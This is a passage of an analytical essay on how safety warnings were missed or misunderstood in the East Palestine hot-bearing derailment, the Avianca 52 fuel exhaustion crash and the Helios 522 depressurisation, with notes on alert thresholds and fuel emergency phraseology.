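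Forty-one minutes before the derailment, a trackside detector at Salem, Ohio, measured the bearing at 103°F above air temperature. It sent an alert to a desk analyst, who did not see it. Nozomi 34's trackside temperatures had also stayed below the alarm value, but the Salem reading triggered an alert, and Norfolk Southern already had written instructions for how the analyst should respond. Those instructions would not have required him to stop the train even if he had read the alert.

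Two federal agencies investigated the derailment. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examines accidents and recommends changes, and the Federal Railroad Administration regulates railway safety. Both traced it to the bearing, but they describe the railroad's alert rules differently in places and disagree about how well the Salem detector worked.

### What the detector measures

A wheel bearing at each end of an axle supports the car and lets the axle turn. When parts inside it begin to rub, friction heats the grease and breaks it down, which causes more friction. Eventually the bearing seizes, the end of the axle overheats and fails, and the car loses its support. A sound bearing usually runs 20 to 25°F hotter than the surrounding air. Railroads therefore give bearing temperatures in degrees above the air temperature, or "above ambient", as does this section.

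A hot bearing detector uses infrared sensors to measure the temperature of the bearings on both sides of a passing train. The simplest test compares each reading with a fixed limit. The system can also compare it with the reading from the other end of the same axle. Both bearings have travelled at the same speed in the same weather, so a large difference suggests that the hotter one is faulty. A trend test compares each reading with the same bearing's readings at earlier detectors, to find a bearing that is still under the limit but warming up.

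The detectors can't measure a bearing between sites, which were 14 miles apart on average on Norfolk Southern's network. They also rely on heat, which is a late symptom. Constantine Tarawneh, who studies bearings at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told an NTSB hearing in June 2023 that the detectors typically find only bearings that are about to fail. According to Trains (2023), a railway magazine, he said vibration sensors mounted on the cars could give warning 50,000 to 100,000 miles before a failure, an estimate from his own research. Acoustic detectors, which pick up the noise of a damaged bearing, also give earlier warning, but American railroads have them in only a few places.

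The three crew members were poorly placed to notice the fault because they were all in the locomotive, 23 cars ahead of it. Jason Cox, a union representative, testified that qualified inspectors worked at several points on the route but did not examine the car. Michael Rush of the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade body, replied that bearings are sealed and that a visual inspection will not usually reveal a defect. He is probably right about the early stages, but by Salem the bearing was giving off visible fire and sparks, so a person sent to look at it there could have spotted the defect much more easily than an inspector in a yard that morning.

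### Alerts to the desk and alarms to the crew

Norfolk Southern's detectors sent the most serious readings by radio to the train crew and electronically to the Advanced Train Control desk, which the railroad ran from Atlanta. Less serious readings went only to the desk, so the crew heard about them only if the desk's analyst, or someone the analyst had told, got in touch. One analyst, working from home, covered the whole network on each 12-hour shift.

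The NTSB and the Federal Railroad Administration agree that a reading above 200°F went to both the crew and the desk. For readings between 170 and 200°F, the NTSB describes a radio alarm to the crew, while the Federal Railroad Administration describes an alert to the desk alone. The rule that Progressive Railroading reproduces fits the NTSB's account better, because it required the train to slow immediately to 8 mph or less until its rear had cleared the detector, and then to stop for inspection. A crew could hardly slow immediately if only the desk had received the alert. The disagreement does not affect the account of this train, because none of its bearing's readings fell within that range.

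Two conditions below those limits raised an alert at the desk. One was a difference of at least 115°F between the bearings on an axle, and the other was a reading more than 90°F above ambient with a Kt value over 4. Kt is a statistical score of how far a bearing's temperature departs from that of comparable bearings across the train. It helps to distinguish one hot bearing from a train whose bearings are all running warm.

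The desk's software also labelled alerts with three-digit codes, and two of them matter here:

| Message | What it meant | Who received it | Did it require an inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute alert | More than 200°F above ambient | Crew and desk | Yes |
| Warm alarm | 170 to 200°F above ambient | Desk; accounts differ about the crew | Yes |
| Code 853, "Condemnable Bearing" | Trending hot over several detectors | Desk | Yes |
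| Code 953, "Bearing Temperature Spike" | A single elevated reading | Desk | No |

An 853 alert therefore obliged the analyst to have the train stopped and the car inspected. A 953 alert did not, and the Federal Railroad Administration lists the duties for it as monitoring the bearing, talking to the crew and e-mailing the railroad's operations center. But according to the NTSB's account, as reported by PBS, the railroad's rules called for no action because there had been only one elevated reading.

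The difference matters less because the procedure set no deadline for any of the three duties. An analyst could keep watching and delay calling the crew without breaking a rule. The procedure also did not specify who should take over if the analyst failed to respond, or what the operations center should do with his e-mail. Norfolk Southern had a precise criterion for reporting a temperature spike, but no threshold for escalating it.

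### From Sebring to East Palestine

The train passed 11 detectors in about its last 120 miles. At the first eight, the bearing measured between 21 and 44°F above ambient. Several readings were above the usual range for a sound bearing, but they showed no steady rise. The bearing was 44°F above ambient at LaCarne in mid-afternoon and slightly cooler at Sebring five hours later.

| Place | Milepost | Time | Reading above ambient | Message |
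|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | 79.9 | 7:47 p.m. | 38°F | None |
| Salem | 69.01 | 8:13 p.m. | 103°F | Code 953 to the desk |
| New Waterford | 54.1 | 8:46 p.m. | No detector | None |
| East Palestine | 49.81 | 8:52 p.m. | 253°F | Absolute alert to crew and desk |

The Salem reading satisfied none of the rules that required an inspection. At 103°F above ambient, it was well below the 170°F threshold. It could not trigger the rule for a bearing 115°F hotter than its partner, because the partner would have had to be colder than the air. It could not count as a trend over several detectors, because it was the first elevated reading. A rule that requires a second elevated reading lets the train travel at least as far as the next detector. That detector was 19 miles away, and the bearing failed just after the train reached it.

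When the alert arrived, the analyst was dealing with three absolute alerts on other trains. He told the Federal Railroad Administration that this was why he did not notice the 953. Attending first to the alerts marked most serious was sensible, but the crews of those three trains should already have heard their alarms by radio, while only the analyst had received the message about the bearing at Salem. An analyst who ranks alerts only by temperature will tend to neglect the ones that nobody else receives.

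He also had no formal breaks for lunch or the bathroom, and told investigators that he often ran to get his lunch and hurried back to the screen. At the June hearing, a questioner said that the desk's supervisor had been asking for more staff, as FreightWaves' *Witness testifies freight car involved in NS train derailment was not inspected* reports. The Federal Railroad Administration concluded that staffing the desk with one analyst may have contributed to the missed alert.

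A security camera at Salem recorded fire and sparks coming from the bearing, and another at New Waterford recorded it glowing. Norfolk Southern did not own the cameras and had no access to the footage until after the derailment.

The alarm at East Palestine worked as the rules intended but came far too late. The detector registered the overheated bearing at 8:52:45, and the radio message reached the crew 34 seconds later, when the engineer was already slowing the train for a red signal. The derailment set off the emergency brakes about a minute after the message.

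NTSB investigators believe the Salem detector read too low (Fortune, 2024), and the fire on the video makes its reading of only 103°F look doubtful. The Federal Railroad Administration found that the railroad had calibrated the detectors on schedule. After observing calibration tests at Sebring, Salem and East Palestine, it concluded that the equipment was working as designed.

Both agencies could be right. A calibration test shows that a sensor measures a known heat source correctly, but not that it picks up the hottest part of a failing bearing rolling past at 32 mph. If both are right, the reading at Salem had an uncertainty that the alert did not show, and the analyst would have had no reason to treat 103°F as a possible underestimate.

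### What the trend showed at Salem

Even if the Salem figure is taken at face value, the bearing had warmed by 65°F since Sebring. What follows is hindsight arithmetic and not a finding by either agency. The rate of increase was

(103 − 38) / (79.9 − 69.01) ≈ 6.0°F per mile.

Extended in a straight line, the temperature passes 170°F about 11 miles beyond Salem, which is some 8 miles before the East Palestine detector. At the detector itself, the line gives

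103 + 6.0 × (69.01 − 49.81) ≈ 218°F.

The actual reading was 253°F, so the bearing heated faster than the line predicts. If the Salem reading was too low, the line would be too shallow, which would explain part of the difference. A failing bearing may also heat faster as it deteriorates.

Two readings are a weak basis for a forecast, and a bearing can warm for harmless reasons. But the rise was far larger than any this bearing had shown earlier in the day. Its largest previous increase between neighbouring detectors was from 27°F at Twinsburg to 43°F at Rootstown, or less than 1°F a mile. The recorded speed was 32 mph at both Sebring and Salem, so a change of speed doesn't obviously explain the rise.

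The desk could therefore have received a more useful message based on data it already had: "Up 65°F in 11 miles. On this trend, over 170°F in another 11 miles. Next detector in 19 miles." The projection could easily have been wrong, but the analyst would have seen that, on that trend, the bearing would pass the limit before anyone measured it again. At the train's average speed after Salem, he would have had a little over 20 minutes before the projected temperature reached 170°F.

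Shortly after the NTSB's preliminary report, William Keppen, a retired locomotive engineer and union official, asked in *The 65-Degree Question* whether such a rise between two nearby detectors should be enough to stop a train for inspection. The Federal Railroad Administration later found that the crew might have identified the failing bearing in time if a 953 had required a stop and inspection. The Salem video shows fire, so a crew member who walked back to the 23rd car would very probably have seen something wrong.

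### How often a warm bearing is a bad one

The railroads' main objection to stricter rules is that most warm readings are not followed by a bearing failure. Rush told the hearing that if thresholds were too low, false stops would congest the network and eventually drive customers to other forms of transport. He described setting the limits as partly an art, based on years of experience with which ones catch defective bearings without constantly stopping trains.

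False alarms are a real problem, as the invented railway showed. But Rush's argument applies most directly to a low fixed limit, which would catch every bearing that runs steadily warm. A rule based on sudden increases would flag different bearings. For example, a bearing that stayed at 100°F all afternoon would exceed a 90°F limit at every detector but never trigger the rule about increases.

Norfolk Southern's own figures are the best available check on how often a trend leads to a real fault. An editor's note to Keppen's article gives counts for 2022 without a source. Detectors took 2.2 billion bearing readings. The desk stopped trains 876 times based on trend analysis, before any alarm went off, and crews stopped 618 times because of a detector alarm.

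Of the 618 alarm stops, 84 (about 14%) involved an overheated bearing and led to the car's removal. In another 181, the equipment was damaged but staff resolved the problem, and in the remaining 353 they resolved the issue and the train went on. The 876 trend stops led to the removal of 158 cars (about 18%). The note also lists 308 inspections that found no issue. If these were all trend stops, they made up 35% of the total, but the note isn't explicit about this.

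So the desk's trend analysis led to the removal of a car slightly more often than the alarms did. This suggests that acting below the alarm limit does not mainly produce wasted stops. It does not prove that the removed bearings were about to fail, since a railroad may remove a car as a precaution. The two groups of stops also differ, because many trend stops presumably followed several warm readings rather than a single spike.

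Judging a rule that stops a train for every 953 alert also requires knowing how many of these alerts the desk received in a year and how many of the bearings were faulty. The rule might be practical for a few thousand alerts a year, but not for hundreds of thousands without a less disruptive check first. Rush's warning about false stops is reasonable in general, but he gave the hearing neither count.

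Rush said the industry had 13 bearing-related derailments in 2022, less than 1% of all accidents. That count measures the outcome better than the calculation the editor uses in a note to argue that the railroad is safe. The editor divides the 242 cars removed in 2022 by the 2.2 billion readings and puts the odds of a derailment like the one in East Palestine at one in a million. The division gives about one in nine million. More importantly, neither figure is the chance of a derailment, because the calculation counts bearings that the railroad caught, and each bearing passes many detectors.

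The counts also help explain what went wrong at the desk that evening. An average of 618 alarm stops a year is fewer than one per 12-hour shift, so three absolute alerts at once was well above the usual load if all three concerned hot bearings. Rush said another large railroad's desk typically had two or three reports to analyse in a shift. One analyst may manage that easily on most nights, but alerts don't arrive at even intervals, and the 953 came while the analyst on duty was busy.

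### A common limit and more detectors

No federal rule set the temperature at which a train had to stop. Each railroad chose its own limits, and these differed, so the same bearing could set off an alarm on one company's track but not on another's, even though it was just as likely to fail.

The industry had common standards for some purposes. Several railroads had begun developing a trend analysis system together in the late 2000s. The AAR and the industry set the system's standards, but each company decided how far to adopt them. The AAR's definition of an overheated bearing originated in billing. Railroads haul many cars that belong to someone else, so they need to agree on when one of them may replace a bearing and charge the owner. The definition was not designed to determine how much longer a train can safely run.

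Jared Hopewell, who was responsible for communications and signals at Norfolk Southern, defended the existing system by saying that bearing-related events had fallen over the decades as detectors spread. That is good evidence that detectors prevent accidents, but little evidence about whether the limits were set correctly, since a system can improve greatly and still fail to act on a warning it has recorded.

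After East Palestine, the large American railroads said they would install about 1,000 more detectors, tighten their alarm thresholds and add acoustic detectors. Six of them pledged to space detectors an average of 15 miles apart and adopt a uniform rule to stop a train at 170°F. Fortune notes that neither change seems likely to have prevented this derailment. A limit of 170°F would have made no difference at Salem, where the reading was 103°F, or at East Palestine, where the bearing had already exceeded the old limit of 200°F. Norfolk Southern's detectors were already an average of 14 miles apart.

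An average permits long gaps between detectors. If 15 miles had been the maximum, the railroad would have needed a detector near New Waterford, where the security camera filmed the glowing bearing, almost exactly 15 miles beyond Salem. Extending the trend from Sebring to Salem gives a reading of about 192°F there, and a straight line between the Salem and East Palestine readings gives about 219°F. Either reading would have exceeded a 170°F limit and stopped the train with about eight minutes left. A maximum distance would have helped more on this stretch than the common threshold, although a stop on the Salem alert would have come half an hour earlier.

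Norfolk Southern also put a second analyst on duty and, by the time of the NTSB's final hearing in June 2024, was trying to staff the desk with three. Having more analysts makes it more likely that someone will notice a 953 but doesn't require them to act on it, so the procedure matters at least as much as the staffing. Cox, the union representative, wanted train crews to receive more alerts directly and in real time instead of through a central office. That would give each alert a second recipient, but a crew usually knows less than the desk about a bearing's history, so the message would have to include the trend as well as the latest temperature.

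After the derailment, the Federal Railroad Administration issued a safety advisory, quoted by Keppen, which recommended among other things that railroads consider real-time trend analysis as a criterion for inspection. Such advisories are not binding. The NTSB went further and called for federal standards for trackside detectors. The safety issues listed in its investigation include the failure of trackside monitoring to diagnose the hot bearing in time (NTSB, 2025).

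Trend analysis could also use a learned system, which gets its behaviour from training data instead of hand-written rules. It could combine speed, weather, load and each bearing's history, whereas a rule such as "over 90°F with a Kt value over 4" uses only two numbers. But with 2.2 billion readings a year, a model that wrongly flagged one reading in a million would produce 2,200 false alerts a year, or about three in each 12-hour shift. It would also have few derailments to learn from, so its developers would probably have to train it on removed bearings, including some removed only as a precaution.

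The content of such a model's reports to the desk would matter as much as its accuracy. A risk score of 0.9 would give an analyst little to check, and if the model were poorly calibrated, the score would not be a reliable probability. It would be much more useful to report the readings behind the score, the expected time before the bearing reached the limit, and the action required. Without a rule requiring action at a given score, the analyst could still keep watching, as the 953 procedure allowed.

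### The vent and burn, New Castle and Elliston

Three days after the derailment, officials also relied on incomplete information when deciding what to do with the tank cars. Five of the derailed cars carried vinyl chloride, a flammable gas under pressure. Norfolk Southern and its contractors told the incident commander, who was in charge of the response, that a dangerous chemical reaction was under way in one of these cars. East Palestine's fire chief, Keith Drabick, testified that he had 13 minutes to decide whether to breach the cars and burn their contents, and that he agreed because he had no other options.

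The company that shipped the vinyl chloride had given dissenting opinions to Norfolk Southern and its contractors, but the incident commander did not know about them. The NTSB later concluded that officials had been wrong to open the cars. The commander's advisers had presented a disputed judgement to him as settled, much as "impossible to judge" became "no hindrance" on Nozomi 34. If he had known of the disagreement, he could at least have asked the shipper directly.

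Two more Norfolk Southern trains derailed within about five months of East Palestine after detectors had recorded bearings above the alarm limit. On 10 May 2023, a bearing on a train bound for the New Castle area of Pennsylvania measured 253°F above ambient at the Vale detector, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary HQ 2023 1847* (2024), the same figure as at East Palestine. The NTSB found problems with the crew's performance, the detector's wiring and the desk's procedures. It also found no federal rules on how railroads should test, inspect and maintain detectors, set their limits or train the staff who use them. A common temperature limit would not fill that gap, because it depends on detectors being correctly wired and maintained.

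By July, Norfolk Southern had lowered its critical alarm to 170°F. Trains' *NTSB issues preliminary report on NS hot-bearing coal train derailment* (2023) describes the derailment of a loaded coal train near Elliston, Virginia, that month. At 5:29 p.m. a detector sent a critical alarm for an axle on the 71st of the train's 105 cars. The crew stopped, and the conductor told the desk that the axle was at least 169°F and that grease was coming out. At 7:42 p.m., about 12.6 miles beyond the detector, 19 cars derailed. This time the crew had received the alarm, stopped the train and reported clear signs of trouble to the desk more than two hours before the derailment.

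## Low fuel without the word "emergency": Avianca 52, 1990

On the night of 25 January 1990, Avianca flight 52, a Boeing 707 from Colombia, ran out of fuel while turning back for a second attempt to land at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport. It crashed at Cove Neck, Long Island, about 16 miles from the airport, and 73 of the 158 people on board died. The first officer had told controllers several times that fuel was short, but he never used the word "emergency". An air traffic controller's duties depend largely on the pilot's choice of words, whereas Norfolk Southern's rule for stopping a train was based on temperature.

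The NTSB's *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991) reports no fault in the engines or fuel system. The crew had taken on about 6,000 pounds more fuel than the flight plan required. The plan allowed 4 hours 40 minutes to reach Kennedy, or 6 hours 8 minutes including all reserves. The aircraft crashed 6 hours 26 minutes after take-off.

The reserves included enough fuel to divert to Boston, the flight's alternate airport. Avianca's computer listed Boston as the alternate for every flight to Kennedy, regardless of the weather. When the airline filed the plan, Boston's forecast was already below the legal minimum for an alternate.

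### Three holds and a missed approach

Fog, wind and heavy traffic had caused long delays at Kennedy. Controllers held the flight for 19 minutes over Norfolk, 29 minutes near Atlantic City and 29 minutes at CAMRN, a point 39 nautical miles south of the airport. The crew raised no concern about fuel in the first two holds, though towards the end of the second they asked about delays at Boston.

Controllers gave the crew an estimated time for leaving the third hold, first 20:30 and then 20:39. The NTSB thinks the crew may have taken these times as promises. At 20:44 the controller changed the estimate to 21:05, and the first officer replied, "I think we need priority". The controller asked how long the flight could hold and what its alternate was. The first officer said it could hold for about five minutes. When the controller asked again about the alternate, he said it had been Boston but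 they could no longer get there, adding "we run out of fuel now". Within half a minute the controller cleared the flight to Kennedy.

The crew apparently believed that controllers now understood their situation. At 20:54 an approach controller turned the aircraft through a full circle to space it from other traffic. The NTSB thinks the crew should have realized from this that they were getting routine service. But at 21:09 the flight engineer said in Spanish that the controllers knew the flight was in trouble and were "giving us priority".

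The captain flew the approach through strong, shifting winds, and the aircraft sank well below the proper descent path. At 21:23 he could not see the runway from 200 feet, so he broke off the landing. He then told the first officer, "tell them we are in emergency". The first officer confirmed a heading to the tower and added, "we'll try once again we're running out of fuel". The tower controller answered "okay". The captain repeated his order and asked whether the first officer had passed it on. The first officer said he had.

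About a minute later the captain told the first officer to say that they had no fuel. The first officer again confirmed a routine instruction before telling the approach controller that they were running out of fuel. At 21:26 the controller said he would take the flight about 15 miles north-east before turning it back, and asked, "Is that fine with you and your fuel?" He asked a good question, because he mentioned both the problem and the plan that might make it worse. The first officer answered, "I guess so thank you very much". Like the technician on Nozomi 34 who raised the main objection to his own request for an inspection, the first officer made it easy for the other person to carry on.

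Two engines failed at about 21:32. The first officer reported this and said, "we need priority please".

### What each controller heard and passed on

The flight passed from the New York en-route centre to the approach facility, then to the Kennedy tower, and back to approach.

| Controller | What he heard about fuel | What he passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Radar controller, en-route centre | Need for priority, five minutes of holding, Boston out of reach, "we run out of fuel now" | Nothing directly to approach; he left that to a colleague |
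| Handoff controller, en-route centre | Need for priority and five minutes of holding | Five more minutes in the hold, or he would send it to its alternate |
| Approach controllers, first attempt | Nothing that suggested a fuel problem | Nothing about fuel |
| Tower controller | "We're running out of fuel" | The aircraft, without the remark |
| Final approach controller, second attempt | "We're running out of fuel sir", "I guess so", two engines lost | A failed engine, reported to the tower |

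The handoff controller began his telephone call to approach at 20:46:24, as the first officer was starting to say that the aircraft could no longer reach Boston. The controller later said he had missed part of that transmission. The approach facility therefore heard about an aircraft that needed to leave the hold soon and could still divert. Accepting the flight seemed to solve that problem.

The NTSB considered it reasonable for both centre controllers to think that the flight had five minutes before it needed to divert. That fits what the handoff controller knew, but it fits the radar controller less well because he had heard that the flight could not divert.

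The tower's omission probably mattered less than it seems to, because the first officer repeated the remark to the approach controller within about half a minute of leaving the tower's frequency. The greater problem was that "running out of fuel" was vague. It could describe an aircraft with an hour of fuel left or one with ten minutes, and stating the number of minutes would have removed the ambiguity.

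### Why "priority" did not work like "emergency"

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, set out controllers' duties in a handbook. A pilot in distress was to say "Mayday", and one with an urgent but less severe problem was to say "Pan-pan". Once a pilot declared an emergency, or the controller decided that one existed, the controller had to give maximum assistance and inform the other facilities concerned. Under the duty to inform, each controller would have told the next about the fuel problem.

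Controllers told investigators that they would respond immediately to "Mayday", "Pan-pan" or "emergency". They said they would do their best for a pilot who asked for "priority", but that the word required no specific response. The handbook defined priority as "precedence, established by order of urgency or importance", and the NTSB was concerned that the controllers gave it so little weight. But the definition did not say what the controller had to do or for how long. The centre's radar controller thought he had met the flight's request for priority when he got it out of the hold.

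The crew had some reason to think "priority" would convey more urgency than it did. Boeing's bulletins on low fuel told pilots to request "priority handling". An Avianca captain testified that instructors came away from Boeing's training believing that controllers treated "priority" and "emergency" alike. Avianca's route manual also described a weaker report, "minimum fuel", that did not imply a need for priority. A pilot who asked for priority could therefore reasonably think he had reported a more serious problem.

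None of this explains why the first officer left out the word "emergency" in his call after the missed approach, even though the captain had used it. The NTSB found the first officer's English good enough for controllers to understand, but criticised the crew's knowledge of standard terminology. It thought the captain's English was probably too limited for him to notice the omission.

### The probable cause and the objections to it

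The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's failure to manage the fuel adequately and to report an emergency before running out of fuel. Contributing factors included the FAA's poor management of the traffic flow and the lack of standard, understandable terms for minimum and emergency fuel.

One board member, Christopher Hart, rejected the point about terminology. He argued that the terms "mayday" and "emergency" already existed and the pilots had failed to use them. Another, Jim Burnett, supported the probable cause but voted against the report because he thought it dealt inadequately with air traffic control. He listed four failures, including the tower's failure to pass on the fuel remark, but accepted that they had not caused the accident. Colombia's aviation authority, by contrast, wanted the cause to include inadequate handling of the flight, and described the full-circle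 turn as an unannounced hold.

Hart was right about the last ten minutes, when a new glossary would probably have made no difference. His objection is weaker for 20:44, when the crew had more time but no rule that defined their fuel state as an emergency. Avianca's only written procedure for minimum fuel applied only when a main tank held 1,000 pounds or less, and it did not specify how much fuel an aircraft should have when it started its approach.

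In 1981, after an earlier accident, the NTSB asked the FAA to make airlines state the fuel quantity below which a landing should not be delayed, but the FAA did not act. The crew of Avianca 52 had no escalation threshold for when to use the words that declare an emergency.

Other airlines partly filled the gap with dispatchers, the ground staff who plan and follow flights. That evening, Pan American crews waiting to land at Kennedy agreed with their dispatchers on exactly when they would divert. The Avianca crew had no recorded contact with a dispatcher after take-off.

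### Minimum fuel and Mayday fuel

Since 15 November 2012, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, has tied two fixed phrases to a calculation. *Fuel Emergencies*, a guide for controllers, explains that "minimum fuel" had previously meant different things to different operators and in different parts of the world.

Both calls depend on the final reserve, which for a jet is 30 minutes of fuel that the crew plans to have left on landing. A pilot reports "minimum fuel" when the flight is committed to one airport and cannot accept further delay, according to the ICAO definition in Transport Malta's *In Flight Fuel Management* (2018). *ICAO changes for minimum and emergency fuel*, from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, describes this as the point at which predicted landing fuel is "approaching" the final reserve. The flight should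 still land safely at that stage if its clearance does not change.

The controller must then tell the pilot what delay to expect, or that there is none. This is also UK law under *SERA.11012 Minimum Fuel and Fuel Emergency*, published by the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA. CAA guidance adds that controllers must report any later increase in the delay but need not give the flight priority. Under ICAO's manual, as quoted by the reference site SKYbrary, controllers also tell the next unit about the aircraft's fuel state when they hand it over, which did not happen with Avianca 52.

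"Mayday fuel" is the stronger call. The pilot must make it when the aircraft is calculated to land with less than the final reserve at the nearest airport where it can land safely. The pilot says "Mayday" three times, followed by "fuel". *Fuel Emergencies* says the pilot should also give the remaining endurance in minutes. The call means that the flight needs priority handling and the pilot expects to receive it. The requirement depends on the fuel predicted at landing, so the pilot makes the call while the reserve is still in the tanks.

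### When each call would have been due on Avianca 52

The figures for Avianca 52 show how the rule works, although it did not exist in 1990 and the calculation is not an NTSB finding. The flight engineer recorded 17,000 pounds of fuel at 19:42, and the engines began to fail at about 21:33. That is a burn rate of roughly 150 pounds a minute, so a 30-minute final reserve would be 4,500 pounds. Suppose that the crew allowed 20 minutes from leaving CAMRN to touchdown. Then

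predicted landing fuel = fuel on board − 150 × minutes to touchdown.

| Time | Fuel on board | Expected time of leaving the hold | Predicted landing fuel | Call due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:18 | 11,600 lb | 20:39 | 5,450 lb | Minimum fuel |
| 20:45 | 7,550 lb | 21:05 | 1,550 lb | Mayday fuel |
| 20:47 | 7,250 lb | 20:47 | 4,250 lb | Mayday fuel |

At 20:18, as the third hold began, the flight would have landed with about six minutes of fuel above its reserve. The plan allowed 7,600 pounds of fuel for the trip from Kennedy to Boston, which would have left about 4,000 pounds, so the flight could already no longer reach Boston with its reserve intact. If the crew had committed to Kennedy, they should have declared "minimum fuel" then, almost half an hour before the first officer asked for priority.

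A "Mayday fuel" call was due as soon as the estimate changed to 21:05. It was still due when the controller released the flight at 20:47, because even a 20-minute arrival would have used some of the reserve.

With routine handling, the arrival took about 37 minutes and used some 2,500 pounds more fuel than an assumed 20-minute arrival with emergency handling. After a 20-minute arrival, the crew would have had about 28 minutes of fuel left if they had missed the approach. The engines actually began to fail less than nine minutes after the missed approach. These estimates depend on the assumed 20 minutes, but emergency handling would very probably have left time for a second attempt.

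A crew applying the rule would also have had to consider other airports. Philadelphia reported visibility of two and a half miles at 20:41, compared with a quarter of a mile at Kennedy.

### Hints, suggestions and commands

A fixed phrase also means the pilot doesn't have to decide how forceful to sound. Fischer and Orasanu (1999) ran four studies of how pilots draw a colleague's attention to a problem and get them to act. Captains generally preferred commands, while first officers mostly used hints. This difference held across nationality and gender.

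To collect one set of answers for Fischer's *Variation in Crew Communication*, representatives of three large American airlines distributed 1,000 booklets to pilots, who had to write down word for word what they would say in each scenario. Of the 161 pilots who replied, 17 had skipped scenarios or had not given exact words, which left 144, including 63 captains.

In another report, Fischer sorted requests into six types. The examples here are invented and concern a storm ahead:

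| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn left." |
| Crew obligation | "We need to turn left." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's turn left." |
| Query | "Which way do you want to turn?" |
| Preference | "I'd rather go left." |
| Hint | "That storm looks bad." |

Rank also affected how pilots announced their own plans. First officers checked that the captain agreed in 57% of such messages, while captains simply stated what they would do in 91% of theirs.

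When Fischer and Orasanu asked American pilots to rate how effective different wordings were, captains and first officers both favoured those that appealed to the crew as a team, though neither group usually used such wording. The pilots judged the sentences without facing a real emergency, so the ratings cannot show whether a busy captain would have changed course. In the booklet study, only about one pilot in six replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in communication.

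By this classification, "we're running out of fuel" is a hint, because it describes a problem and leaves the listener to work out what to do. Rank does not explain why the first officer hinted, since the captain had ordered him to declare an emergency. The research concerns pilots speaking to each other, whereas he was speaking to a stranger on a busy radio frequency.

A review described by the Flight Safety Foundation has the same limit. It covers first officers' tendency to doubt themselves and assume that the captain is competent, and cites a study in which the monitoring pilot was more assertive about an outside threat than about a possible error by the pilot at the controls. This could explain why a first officer would hesitate to question the captain's fuel planning, but not why he would hesitate to repeat the captain's own word to a controller.

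### The phrases in use at Birmingham and Manchester

Crews can still declare an emergency too late. Whether pilots avoid declaring one because they fear a penalty or paperwork came up during the Avianca investigation. FAA officials confirmed that they required a written report, but said they would take no unwarranted action against the pilot. The exchange shows that the concern existed in 1990, but it doesn't show how common the concern is now.

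The rule also relies on a prediction. A crew that expects the next approach to succeed may calculate in good faith that it will land with more than the final reserve, then miss the approach and find that it should already have made the call.

A crew that correctly declares a fuel emergency may still not be the next to land. AAIB (2025), a bulletin from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes a TUI Boeing 787 holding for Manchester in high winds in December 2023. East Midlands, its alternate, refused it for lack of capacity, so it went to Birmingham, where windshear forced it to abandon its first approach. The crew declared "Mayday fuel", but controllers there cleared another aircraft to land first, which added 25 nautical miles to the 787's flight, according to The Independent.

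The NZ Herald reports that the 787 landed safely with 1.2 tonnes of fuel, below the required minimum of 1.9 tonnes. If 1.9 tonnes was 30 minutes of fuel, it had about 19 minutes left. At an assumed 180 knots, the extra distance would have taken a little over eight minutes and used about half a tonne. The delay therefore accounts for most of the shortfall, though the aircraft would probably have landed slightly below the minimum without it. The phrase made the crew's need clear, but it could not remove the traffic that was already close to landing.

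On 3 October 2025, a Ryanair Boeing 737 flying from Pisa to Prestwick in Scotland landed at Manchester nearly out of fuel. AVweb's *Ryanair Flight Lands With Six Minutes of Fuel Remaining* reports that it had diverted after three failed landing attempts during Storm Amy, and that flight logs showed about 220 kg of fuel left. The crew had issued a "fuel Mayday", according to McDonald (2025) in *Ryanair flight comes within six minutes of 'running out of fuel'*. The AAIB called the landing a "serious incident" and opened an investigation.

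The published account of the fuel comes from the logs and the press, not from AAIB findings. Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Boeing 737-8AS (WL) 9H-QBD, Friday 3 October 2025* warns that its information comes only from news, social media or unofficial sources. If 220 kg was six minutes of fuel, a 30-minute reserve would be about 1,100 kg, so the aircraft landed with roughly a fifth of that reserve.

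That does not show that the crew declared the emergency late. An undated summary by Particle.news places two of the failed attempts at Prestwick and the third at Edinburgh, with the emergency declared on the approach to Manchester. If the summary is right, the fuel prediction to check is the one the crew could have made as they left Edinburgh. If it was already below about 1,100 kg on landing at the nearest safe airport, the crew should have declared "Mayday fuel" then.

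## One warning horn with two meanings: Helios 522, 2005

Helios Airways flight 522, a Boeing 737-300, took off from Larnaca in Cyprus at 06:07 UTC on 14 August 2005, bound for Prague via Athens. The cabin did not pressurise properly, and both pilots passed out from lack of oxygen. The autopilot flew the aircraft to Athens and circled there until the fuel ran out. All 121 people on board died. The ambiguous report came from the aircraft itself, rather than from a first officer as on Avianca 52. The same warning horn meant one thing on the ground and another in the air.

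### A selector left in manual

A 737's engines feed compressed air into the cabin, and the pressurisation system controls how much escapes through a valve. "Cabin altitude" is the height at which the outside air has the same pressure as the cabin air. A computer moves the valve to keep the cabin altitude at or below about 8,000 ft when the mode selector is set to AUTO, but the pilots have to move it themselves when the selector is set to MAN (manual).

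AAIASB's *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006), from Greece's air accident board, traces the wrong setting to work done the night before. Cabin crew had reported bangs and a freezing seal at a rear door, so a ground engineer pressurised the parked aircraft to look for leaks. He said he put the selector back to AUTO afterwards, but the board concluded that he had not. A memory chip in the pressure controller showed that the system was in manual during the climb. Boeing's maintenance manual listed steps for returning the aircraft to its initial condition after the test, but resetting the selector was not one of them.

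The pilots then missed the setting in the preflight procedure, in the checklist that followed, and in the checklist after take-off. A green light marked MANUAL was on throughout, but green does not usually indicate a fault, and a first officer doing 40 to 80 preflight actions from memory tends to see what he expects. The preflight checklist also combined air conditioning and pressurisation in a single item, whose answer ended in "SET". Many pilots told the board informally that they gave that answer after checking only the cruise and landing altitudes.

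### From the horn to the last radio call

At 06:12:38, as the aircraft climbed through 12,040 ft, the cabin altitude passed 10,000 ft and the horn sounded. The pilots should have put on their oxygen masks at once and stopped the climb. On the ground, the same horn sounds if a pilot opens the throttles for take-off with the flaps, trim or speed brakes wrongly set, and the right response is to close the throttles.

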